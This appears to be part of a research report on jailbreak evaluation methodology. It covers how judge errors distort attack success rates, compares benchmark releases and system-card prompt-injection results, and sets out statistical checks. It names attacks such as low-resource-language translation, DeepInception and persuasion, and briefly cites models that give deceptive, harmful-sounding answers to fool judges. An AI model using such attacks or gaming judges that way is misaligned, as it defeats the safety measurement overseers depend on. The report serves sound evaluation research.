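To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored responses an average of 0.48 higher than people did, and StrongREJECT 0.01 higher. Phrase matching's ranking of the methods by effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it scored higher tended to be the ones people rated as less effective. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85.

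Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing to comply. They tried 37 methods on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so refusals could not explain changes in the quality of its answers. The methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These methods also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

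This may be less true of current models. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research that found the loss of ability disappears as models become more capable. If so, empty answers inflated the success rates of older models more than those of newer ones, and a fall in phrase-matching ASR may overstate how much safer models have become.

### From first place to last

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges in October 2026, using eight attacks on three models with the same 50 requests. One judge looked for refusal phrases, and one was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model, which followed StrongREJECT's instructions and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. These are some of the success rates, averaged over the three models:

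| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource-language attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu, for which models have had little training text. It ranked first of the eight attacks under phrase matching and the classifier, but last under the model judge. No judge was the strictest for every attack, since DeepInception had no successes under the classifier. The choice of judge mattered less for comparing models, because Vicuna had the highest average ASR under all three judges.

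Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for these responses, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was wrong. The judges may have been applying different definitions correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 low-resource-language responses from Vicuna that the classifier had scored and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of its successes were translations. If success means helping with the harmful request, those 21 were mistakes. There is no similar evidence for DeepInception. The classifier may have missed harmful content inside the fiction, or the model judge may have wrongly counted fiction as help.

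#### Judges compared with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the labels most often. On a set of 400 responses, it matched them 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT. JADES's developers created that set, which makes the result less convincing, but JADES also came first on a set from JailMeter's developers, with 95.2% agreement.

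High agreement can hide serious errors. People labelled 73 of the 330 responses in the JailMeter set as successes. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with these labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that called every response a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge found about 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted about 30 failures as successes. It would therefore report an ASR of 26%, close to the 22% from the human labels, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were false.

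A judge's accuracy can also change with the model it runs on. Huang and colleagues reported 97.27% accuracy for JailMeter on their own set. Mu ran JailMeter on the same set with the model that most of the other judges used, and it was no more accurate than JADES, which reached 95.2%.

### How judge error changes the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes on a one-shot rate. It has three quantities:

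- α is the true success rate, the share of responses that really are successes.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge wrongly marks as successes.

The judge's successes come from two groups. Real successes make up a share α of the responses, and the judge catches a share TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge wrongly accepts a share FPR of those. Adding the two gives

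expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It can still make different kinds of mistakes on the two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

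The measured success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for B. B looks easier to jailbreak by 14 percentage points, although the two are equally vulnerable. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems and is equally accurate overall on each.

False positives matter more as models become more robust, because there are more failed attacks that the judge can mislabel as successes. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and a new model halves the true success rate from 2% to 1%. The expected ASR falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%, and most of the reported successes are false in both cases. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would have an expected ASR of 5%.

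### The error rates that MLCommons reports

The MLCommons judge, which combines several language models, missed 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled as violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues chose it as the best compromise among the candidates they tried and tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false alarms.

Readers might hope to use these error rates to correct the benchmark's results. Rearranging the formula gives

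α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The following is a new calculation from the published figures, not one that Maple and colleagues made. The TPR is 1 − 0.164 = 0.836, the FPR is 0.379, and the ASR across all systems and attacks was 18.65%. Therefore

α = (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −0.42.

A true success rate can't be −42%, so the error rates from the labelled sample can't apply to the whole test. With a false positive rate (FPR) of 37.9%, the judge should have flagged at least 37.9% of the responses even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. As long as the judge was more likely to flag a violation than a safe response, its FPR during the test was at most 18.65%, less than half the published figure.

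The labelled sample had 859 responses from 12 systems, based on 15 requests and 10 attacks, while the test used eight systems, 264 requests and 11 attacks. MLCommons added two attacks to the benchmark too late for the sample to include them. The sample may also have contained a smaller share of plain refusals, which are easy to recognise as safe. If the judge never flagged a plain refusal but flagged 38% of other safe responses, its false positive rate would be 38% in a sample without refusals and 19% in a test where half the safe responses were refusals.

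Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise and add that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. This difference in difficulty could distort the Resilience Gap, the rise in unsafe responses under attack. Suppose 5% of responses are unsafe with or without an attack, and the judge correctly flags 85% of them in both conditions. If it also wrongly flags 7% of safe responses to plain requests and 15% of safe responses to attacked ones, the measured unsafe rate will rise from 10.9% to 18.5%. These values are invented, but they nearly reproduce the benchmark's rise from 11.08% to 18.65%, even though the attacks in the example have no effect. To rule this out, evaluators need to measure the judge's errors on plain and attacked requests separately.

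### Why a new model can change the judge's errors

A judge that worked well on last year's model may work badly on its successor, because the successor writes differently.

Newer models may give longer answers. A phrase-matching judge is more likely to find an apology or a warning in a longer answer, so the ASR can fall even if the model is just as helpful to attackers. Language-model judges can also have trouble, since the harmful part may be a few lines in a long, mostly irrelevant text. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that judge error may explain why Mazeika and colleagues measured lower success rates when models wrote more.

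Phrase matching misjudges partial refusals in both directions. It counts a safe completion, which leaves out the dangerous details, as a successful attack, so a model trained to give safe completions, like GPT-5, looks worse than it is. When a response opens with a refusal but then gives the instructions, phrase matching counts the attack as failed. Timm and colleagues told their labellers to ignore the opening and judge what the response went on to provide.

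Some attackers ask for the answer in a code, a data format or a story. Weak models often respond with nonsense, but a more capable one may produce a correct encoded answer that the judge can't read. MLCommons tries to decode such responses before scoring them, but it still had to leave one attack out of its results because of a problem with the judge.

An answer's tone can affect how a model rates it, even when the information stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone lowered the average rating by 0.44 points with one model and 1.95 with another. The ratings measured quality rather than harmfulness, but the result is a reason to check whether a new model's style affects a harmfulness judge.

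*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research in which models responded to harmful requests with deceptive answers that sounded harmful and fooled the judges. A model that did this more often than its predecessor could have a higher ASR while giving attackers less real help.

Judge error does vary between models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that span several messages, compared two automated judges with people on responses from five models. One judge, based on GPT, agreed with people especially poorly on the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. The ASRs for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B also differed by about 30% between two newer judges.

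### Checking and correcting the judge

#### Human labels for each system

The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of responses from every system and attack in the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. Evaluators can then correct each ASR with the rearranged formula. For the two systems in the earlier example, the corrected rates are (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which both equal the true rate of 50%.

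Timm and colleagues checked the automated judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard by labelling 600 responses from four models. The judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. Its miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%, so judge error probably doesn't distort a comparison between those two models.

The check is weaker for the most robust models. The final labels included no successful jailbreaks of Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the share that the judge would miss on these models is unknown. Except for Gemini, the labelled models were also predecessors of the ones in the main results. The leaderboard's ranking is still believable, because people found no jailbreaks in 100 responses each from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the difference between 63 universal jailbreaks and none is large. Confirming a smaller difference would require labels from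 the newer models.

Missed jailbreaks can also lower FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, which must succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. With a miss rate of 23.6%, an attack that actually worked on 95% of the requests would have an expected ASR of about 73% and would usually fall below the threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average. This may help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any model. However, ten expert-chosen attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass the threshold in biology, so the misses didn't make it unreachable.

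Human labels can also be wrong. Timm and colleagues re-examined the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without showing the reviewers either verdict. The reviewers reversed 18 of the human labels. The judge had appeared to miss all five jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, but the reviewers decided that none of the five was a jailbreak. Because the review covered only disagreements, it could remove apparent judge errors but not reveal new ones. Also reviewing some of the cases where the judge and the labeller agreed would give a fairer estimate of the judge's accuracy.

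#### Panels and thresholds

A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one model, but the judges can disagree widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco gave five judges the same 6,840 flagged attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%, and the other three labeled between 58% and 66%. If Franco had required a unanimous vote, the panel could have confirmed at most 20.0% of the attempts.

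Using one panel of judges for every model can still distort the differences between models, though Franco argues that it leaves them intact. Even if the panel's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for every model, the measured difference shrinks to TPR − FPR times its true size. If these rates vary between models, the models' order can change. Judges may also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't replace human labels.

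Recalculating the results with different thresholds, as Franco did with the number of votes, shows which conclusions depend on the threshold. Evaluators can do the same with the cut-off for a StrongREJECT score. A ranking that holds at every threshold is more trustworthy, though recalculating would not reveal a bias that affects every threshold.

#### Rescoring saved responses

If two studies used different judges, researchers can run one judge on the saved responses from both, so that the same definition of success applies to each. This costs much less than repeating the attacks and works even when the older model is no longer available. The judge may still make more mistakes on one model than on the other, so researchers need human labels for responses from both models.

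Rescoring is less reliable for adaptive attacks that stop at the first apparent success. Suppose the original judge accepted an empty answer on the third try and the attack ended there. A stricter judge will reject that answer, but the attack might have succeeded on a fourth try. The rescored ASR may therefore be too low, and this error will be larger for the older study if its judge was more lenient.

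## How to compare results from different years

In the MLCommons benchmark, models gave a smaller share of safe responses when requests included a jailbreak than when they did not. The average difference fell from 19.8 percentage points in October 2025 to 7.57 in October 2026. Maple and colleagues did not treat this as direct evidence of progress because the test had changed too much, but the published details give some idea of how much each change could matter.

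### From 19.8 points to 7.57

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the earlier release, version 0.5. It differs from version 1.0 in almost every part of the test:

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, names withheld | 8, named |
| Requests | 1,200 in 12 hazard categories | 264 in 11 hazard categories |
| Attacks | included some spread over several messages | 11, all in a single message |
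| Judge | one language model | several language models |
| Real violations that the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses that the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Average gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

The mix of systems may matter most. In version 1.0, the average gap was 7.57 points across all eight systems and about 21 points across the three smaller ones, so the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5 points ((8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5). On these results, a panel split equally between small and large systems would average about 10 points, and a panel would have to be about 94% small systems to average 19.8. MLCommons withheld the names of the 39 systems in version 0.5, so outsiders can't tell how many were small.

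The 21-point average depends heavily on how one model is classified. Maple and colleagues count Google's Gemma 4 31B as a large system, although the boundary between their size classes is 31 billion parameters. The model did slightly better under attack than on plain requests, so counting it as small would have brought the average for small systems below 16 points.

The change of judge probably explains less. If a judge makes the same errors on plain and attacked requests, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. This factor was 0.53 for the old judge (82.9% − 29.7%) and 0.46 for the new one (83.6% − 37.9%). The new judge would therefore measure the old judge's 19.8-point gap as about 17 points, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. This estimate is rough because the published error rates can't have held throughout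 the version 1.0 test.

Version 1.0 also left out requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. If version 0.5 had the same number of requests in each category, this change alone can't explain the fall. Even if the gap for specialised advice had been 100 points, the largest possible, the other 11 categories would have needed an average gap of 12.5 points for the overall gap to reach 19.8.

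MLCommons reports that none of the 39 systems in version 0.5 did better under attack than on plain requests, whereas three of the eight in version 1.0 did. This is one sign of a real change, but judge errors could also explain it. MLCommons could learn a lot by running some of the version 0.5 systems through the version 1.0 test.

### What three system cards kept and changed

Developers change their tests between models too. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. In 2026, Anthropic published a card for Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and the card for Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. (Fable 5.2 arrived in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The September card describes these changes:

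| Test | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | made routine updates and gave older models new scores |
| Conversations with a simulated user | kept most topics, but replaced the test on influence operations and now counts partial help as harmful |
| Automated attacks on cyber safeguards | removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded the model that checks for cheating and retested three older models |
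| Outside red-teamers' cyber tasks | kept the tasks of two testing companies, but had loosened its policy since Fable 5 |
| Automated prompt injection | corrected an error in the settings, added a stronger attacker and tested four models with both attackers |

Readers can compare models within the September card, because Anthropic ran the older models on the updated tests. The automated cyber test, for example, gives an attacker model 400 calls to the tested system and lets the attacker return to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 were about equally robust on the new version of this test. Comparing a score from the June card with one from the September card is much riskier, even when the tests have the same name.

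Prompt injection results show how misleading a comparison between reports can be. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a code file, and succeeds if the agent follows it. This isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense, since the attacker isn't the user, but the measurement problem is the same. In a blog post about the June card, Digital Applied (2026) gives Fable 5's rate on coding tasks as 0.41%. In the September card, the rate on what appears to be the same test is 9.70% for Fable 5 and 9.26% for Fable 5.1. Comparing June's 0.41% with September's 9.26% would suggest that the newer model was more than 20 times as easy to attack, but the September results show almost no difference between the two models.

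One likely reason for the jump is that in September Anthropic let Opus 4.8 answer the requests that Fable's filters had flagged, as it does for ordinary users. That can't be the only reason, because Digital Applied gives Opus 4.8's own rate in June as only 2.09%. Other settings must have changed too, or the tests were less alike than they appear.

Results on the same tasks aren't comparable if the definition of success has changed. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 on the tasks from the two earlier cards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that its policy allowed what the model had done in all 11. In four of them, the testers got a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. After Fable 5, Anthropic began letting ordinary users search source code for vulnerabilities, so the same response could count as a failure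 for Fable 5 and as acceptable for Fable 5.1.

Making a test fair to all current models can make it less useful for comparisons over time. The models that people attacked in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on its prompt-injection benchmark than later models, so Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models. This makes the comparison among the remaining models fairer, but the chart no longer shows how they compare with the older ones.

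### Two models and two tests

When both the model and the test have changed, there are four possible results:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
| New model | C | D |

A comparison between years often has only A and D, and the difference between them mixes the change of model with the change of test. B is usually missing, because evaluators tend to spend their budget on the newest models. Running the old model on the new test fills this gap and splits the total change into two parts:

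D − A = (D − B) + (B − A).

D − B is the difference between the models on the new test, and B − A is the effect of the new test on the old model. Running the new model on the old test gives C instead, and splits the change differently:

D − A = (C − A) + (D − C).

C − A is the difference in success rate between the two models on the old test, and D − C is the effect of the new test on the new model's success rate. Either rerun separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the test, but the two can give different results because a model may have improved against one attack and not another.

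The September card has all four results for prompt injection in coding tasks. Gray Swan supplied an older attacker and a stronger one, and each made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. These are the success rates per attempt, without Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection:

| | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

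Fable 5.1, the newer model, had the lower success rate under both attackers. The improvement was 0.4 points with the older attacker and 30 points with the stronger one. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right figures would make the newer model look almost six times as easy to attack, but the stronger attacker accounts for that whole rise.

Even with all four figures, readers need to know which model gave the answers. Under the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, so that column mostly compares Opus 4.8 with itself. Under the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic attributes almost all of the 30-point difference to these handovers to Opus 4.8, so the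 difference reflects the filters around the two Fable models more than their training.

#### The missing run in Franco's study

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tested Fable 5 only with an older attacker model, which had a 2.72% success rate, and Fable 5.1 only with a newer one, which had an 8.19% success rate. Franco writes that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle how much of the rise came from the attacker. The whole rise would be due to the tested model if that run gave 2.72%, and to the attacker if it gave 8.19%.

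Running either the newer attacker on Fable 5 or the older attacker on Fable 5.1 would separate the effect of the attacker from the effect of the model. The run on Fable 5 is more useful to someone choosing between the two models today, because people now have less reason to use the older attacker.

A small version of this test would be enough to check the most striking result, the rise from 0.42% to 7.63% under one-shot persuasion, which needs only one prompt per request. With 500 randomly chosen requests, the newer attacker should succeed against Fable 5 about twice if changing the attacker made no difference, and about 38 times if that change explained the whole rise. Random variation would almost never hide a difference that large.

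For tree search, Franco would have to change the scorer as well as the attacker to match the Fable 5.1 round.

Anthropic has changed Fable 5's filters since its launch, so the current system may differ from the one Franco first tested. Repeating a sample of the original test with the older attacker would show whether it does. If the result is no longer close to the original, the newer attacker was tested on a different version of Fable 5.

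### Connecting two years without a full rerun

Evaluators can't always rerun the old model, because its provider may have withdrawn it. The other ways to connect results from different years each depend on an assumption that may be false.

#### A shared core of requests

Evaluators can keep some requests in every release of a target set and compare models on those requests alone. This works as long as a lower success rate on them reflects greater safety in general, which it won't if the requests leak and developers train their models to refuse them.

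Private requests that match the core ones can reveal a leak. Suppose the old model fulfils 20% of both kinds of request, while the new model fulfils 5% of the core requests and 18% of the private ones. The rate fell by 15 percentage points on the core requests but only 2 on the private ones, so most of the improvement doesn't extend to requests that the developer hasn't seen. The old model's equal rates show that the private requests weren't simply harder to refuse.

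The two MLCommons releases may share a small set of requests by chance, because both drew from the same public practice set of about 12,000. If the 1,200 requests in version 0.5 were a random tenth of that set, about 26 of the 264 in version 1.0 would also have been in version 0.5. MLCommons could use these to compare how the two groups of systems responded to plain requests, as long as the same judge scored all the responses. Comparing responses to the attacked versions would also require using the same attacks.

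For the next release, MLCommons plans to take its requests from its private set. This makes a leak less likely, but the results won't be comparable with those from earlier releases unless MLCommons also keeps some of the old requests.

#### A reference system

Evaluators can also test the same reference system every year and report how other systems compare with it. MLCommons divides each system's rate of unsafe responses by the reference system's rate. A system with a rate of 12%, compared with 10% for the reference, gets a ratio of 1.2. If a harder test raises both rates by half, to 18% and 15%, the ratio is still 1.2.

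Using a reference system to compare results from different tests assumes that a new test changes every system's rate in the same proportion. That assumption fails badly for the prompt-injection results in the September card. Fable 5.1's rate was 3.5 times Opus 5's under the older attacker (9.26% against 2.68%) but 0.6 times Opus 5's under the stronger one (56.87% against 90.93%). With Opus 5 as the reference, Fable 5.1 looks much weaker in the first test and clearly stronger in the second. An evaluator with several reference systems would be more likely to notice a problem like this.

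The reference also has to stay the same. In version 1.0, MLCommons used whichever small system had the second-lowest rate of unsafe responses to plain requests. If the system chosen this way next year is safer, unchanged systems will get worse grades. A system with a rate of 12% is graded "Good" when the reference's rate is 10%, but only "Fair" when it is 6%. An open-weight model is a better reference than a hosted one, because the evaluators can keep a copy of it.

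#### Fixed category shares

If two years' target sets contain different proportions of each kind of request, evaluators can recalculate both overall rates with the same category shares.

The calculation assumes that the requests within each category are equally difficult in both years. If the new requests about weapons are blunter than the old ones, the model will refuse more of them, and the reweighted results will make this look like an improvement in the model. Reweighting also makes chance differences larger when it gives a lot of weight to a category with few requests.

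The same method could adjust for the share of small systems in the two MLCommons panels, but only MLCommons has the information to make that adjustment. The method could not adjust for a kind of system that is missing from one of the panels.

#### One judge for both years

Rescoring both years' saved responses with the same judge removes only the difference caused by changing judges. For MLCommons, this would measure how many of the 12 points are due to the new judge; the current rough estimate is 3.

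Rescoring an earlier study's responses with a new judge depends on someone having kept all of them, including the apparent failures. For example, a new judge that saw only the responses flagged in Franco's study could reject some of them but could not find successes that the original scorer had missed.

The old judge may not work at all on the new responses. Goel and colleagues had to replace MLCommons' earlier safety judge partly because some attack prompts were too long for its component models to process.

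### How much of a difference could be chance

Even if nothing but the model has changed, two success rates will usually differ a little by chance. Suppose an attack reaches 20% of target behaviours on an old model and 10% on a new one. If the evaluators tested each model on a separate random sample of n behaviours, with one attempt at each, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ],

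where p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.10. About 95% of intervals calculated in this way will contain the true difference. The same 10-point fall is much stronger evidence with more behaviours:

| Behaviours per model | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|
| 24 | −10 to 30 points |
| 50 | −4 to 24 points |
| 264 | 4 to 16 points |
| 1,200 | 7 to 13 points |

With 50 behaviours, the new model could be slightly worse than the old one or far better. With 264, the total in MLCommons version 1.0, it is probably better, but the improvement could be as small as 4 points. Version 1.0 has 24 requests per hazard, far too few to establish a 10-point difference between two systems on a single hazard.

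#### Models tested on the same behaviours

This formula assumes the two samples are independent, so it is wrong when both models are tested on the same behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to elicit from any model and others are hard, and this variation affects both models' results. A paired analysis, such as McNemar's test, removes it.

Let u be the share of behaviours that the attack reached only on the old model, and v the share that it reached only on the new one. The fall in the success rate is u − v, and its 95% interval is approximately

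(u − v) ± 1.96 × √[ (u + v − (u − v)²)/n ].

With 100 shared behaviours, an attack that reaches 20 on the old model and 10 on the new one could produce any of these results:

| Reached on both | Only on the old model | Only on the new model | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 to 16 points |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 0 to 20 points |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | −1 to 21 points |

In the top row, the new model has ten fewer weaknesses and no new ones, and 100 shared behaviours give as precise an answer as 264 separate ones would. In the middle row, the attack's successes on the two models overlap only as much as they would by chance, so pairing adds no precision. These formulas are unreliable when the models differ on only a few behaviours, and an exact McNemar's test is safer in that case. For example, if the attack succeeded on five of 50 behaviours against only the old model and on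 none against only the new one, the interval would exclude zero, even though a split that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

A shared core also lets researchers pair results from different years, so they need far fewer requests for the same precision than if each year used entirely different ones. The core can still be too small. With only 26 shared requests, a fall from 20% to 10% would have a margin of error of about 12 points even in the best case, where the new model introduced no new weaknesses.

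#### Many attempts at the same behaviour

Making more attempts at each behaviour is cheaper than writing new requests, but it adds less information. If an attack has already succeeded nine times on one request, a tenth success is no surprise. Suppose evaluators make K attempts at each of n behaviours, and let ρ be the correlation between attempts at the same behaviour. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. The attempts are then worth about

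n × K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. For 50 behaviours with ten attempts at each, and rates per attempt of 20% and 10%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 6 to 14 points |
| 0.5 | 91 | 0 to 20 points |
| 1 | 50 | −4 to 24 points |

Putting n = 500 into the simple formula gives the top row, however closely related the attempts are. To avoid this, evaluators can calculate a success rate for each behaviour and measure how much these rates vary between behaviours. If they tested both models on the same behaviours, they can instead calculate the difference between the two models' success rates on each behaviour and measure how much these differences vary.

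Anthropic's prompt-injection results come from 8,000 attempts per model but only 40 scenarios. In the worst case, where all 200 attempts at a scenario have the same result, the margin of error for the 30-point difference between 86.87% and 56.87% would be about 19 points, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. But the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Fable 5 and in 38 against Fable 5.1, and a difference of two scenarios could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that attacks on Fable 5.1 fail more often, but very weak evidence that it would stop a persistent attacker in more scenarios.

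#### Systems as a sample

A claim that models in general have become safer also depends on which systems the evaluators tested. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark tested eight. Even if every small system had a gap of 21 points and every large one a gap of −0.5, an average over eight randomly chosen systems would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The average gap for all such systems could then be anywhere from about −2 to 17 points. The real margin is probably larger, because gaps also vary among systems of similar size. This calculation is only a rough guide, because MLCommons chose the most downloaded models instead of a random sample. Testing more systems would reduce this uncertainty, but adding more requests would not.

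## What evaluators should record and publish

Evaluators can match, reweight or rescore an old result only if the original testers recorded what they did, and often they didn't. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and that their released code often leaves out the calculation. A useful record covers the tested system, the target set, the attack, the judge and the result.

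### The record

Each entry guards against a particular false comparison:

| Part | What to record | False comparison it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tested system | Exact snapshot or weights | treating two models with one name as the same model |
| | Dates of the test | comparing last spring's filters with today's as if nothing had changed |
| | Temperature, reasoning setting, response limit | crediting a model with the effect of its settings |
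| | System prompt | calling a model safer when only its instructions differ |
| | Filters and fallback models | comparing a bare model with a filtered product |
| Target set | Source and version | comparing requests a developer has trained on with new ones |
| | Selection rule | comparing requests chosen for difficulty with ordinary ones |
| | Requests per category | mistaking a change of subject for a change in the model |
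| | Baseline rate | crediting an attack with requests the model fulfils anyway |
| Attack | Method and settings | comparing one attack at its best with another at its defaults |
| | Code version | treating two implementations as the same attack |
| | Attacker model | mistaking a better attacker for a weaker target |
| | Attempt budget | comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate |
| | Stopping rule | comparing a search that quit early with one that used its whole budget |
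| Judge | Criteria for success | comparing answers that merely avoid refusal with useful harmful ones |
| | Version and instructions | treating two judges with one name as the same judge |
| | Error rates for each system | mistaking judge error for a difference between models |
| Result | Formula | comparing a share of attempts with a share of behaviours |
| | Denominator | comparing a rate over all attempts with a rate over answered ones |
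| | Exclusions | comparing a complete test with one that dropped awkward cases |
| | Uncertainty | treating a chance difference as a real one |

The code version is easy to overlook. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, their ASRs differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. A 5-point gap between two papers that used the same attack may therefore be due only to differences in the code.

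Excluding requests from the count can change the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests, and the server fails to respond to another 30. The ASR is 20% if evaluators count the failed calls as refusals and 29% if they leave them out. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to record failed calls and retries.

Evaluators who publish a judge's error rates should also say who produced the human labels. For the MLCommons benchmark, nine people labelled the same 40 responses and mostly agreed on which were violations (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on whether a response treated the harm as acceptable (0.54) or helped someone cause it (0.63). One person then labelled each of the remaining 819 responses. A reader told only that people had labelled 859 responses would probably trust the labels too much.

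### Filling in the record for one study

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco publishes raw counts and a long list of limitations, so the gaps in the record are fairly easy to find:

| Entry | What Franco gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | exact identifiers |
| Dates | two rounds some months apart | the dates |
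| Settings | nothing | temperature, reasoning setting, response limit |
| System prompt | nothing specific | whether there was one |
| Filters | a statement that the test does not model production filters | which filters were active anyway |
| Source | a "curated" collection of 7,826 requests | where the requests came from |
| Selection rule | sizes that follow documented kinds of harm | the rule, and any check for duplicates |
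| Category counts | 10 categories and 55 subcategories | a list of counts, though the results imply most of them |
| Baseline rate | nothing | the success rate of plain requests |
| Method | four attacks and their main settings | which persuasion strategy each prompt used |
| Code version | the name of the tool, HackAgent | the version |
| Attacker model | the names of both | their temperature and other settings |
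| Attempt budget | limits on each search | the number of prompts each search used |
| Stopping rule | early stopping, controlled by a scorer | the score that ends a search |
| Criteria | at least four of five judges find real harm | the judges' instructions |
| Judge version | five model names | snapshots and settings |
| Error rates | nothing | human labels for each system |
| Formula | confirmed jailbreaks divided by attempts | – |
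| Denominator | attempts for each attack and model | – |
| Exclusions | unfinished tests and the share of empty responses | why the responses were empty |
| Uncertainty | nothing | intervals, and the result for each request |

The missing baseline is the most serious gap. Franco shows five requests that Opus 4.8 fulfilled under attack and writes that none of them succeeds when stated plainly, but gives no results for plain requests. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33% of plain requests through the API. Anthropic used different requests and a different judge, so that figure may not apply here. But if Franco's requests had a similar baseline, much of the 7.63% success rate for persuasion against Fable 5.1 may not have been due to persuasion. The model would still have given those harmful answers, but its developer would need to fix a different problem.

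A baseline would also have required fairly few attempts. Sending every request to one model without a jailbreak takes 7,826, a sixth of the number Franco made in static attacks against Opus 4.8.

Recording which filters were active is nearly as important. Franco writes that the test did not model production safeguards, but elsewhere describes the models as in "hardened configurations". In the two shared attacks, 44% of Fable 5's responses were empty. These may include failed calls as well as refusals and filter blocks, and readers need a count of each.

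The missing intervals matter less, because readers can estimate them from the counts. Fable 5.1's pooled rate of 8.19% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points if all attempts are independent, and about 0.6 if the two attacks always have the same result on the same request.

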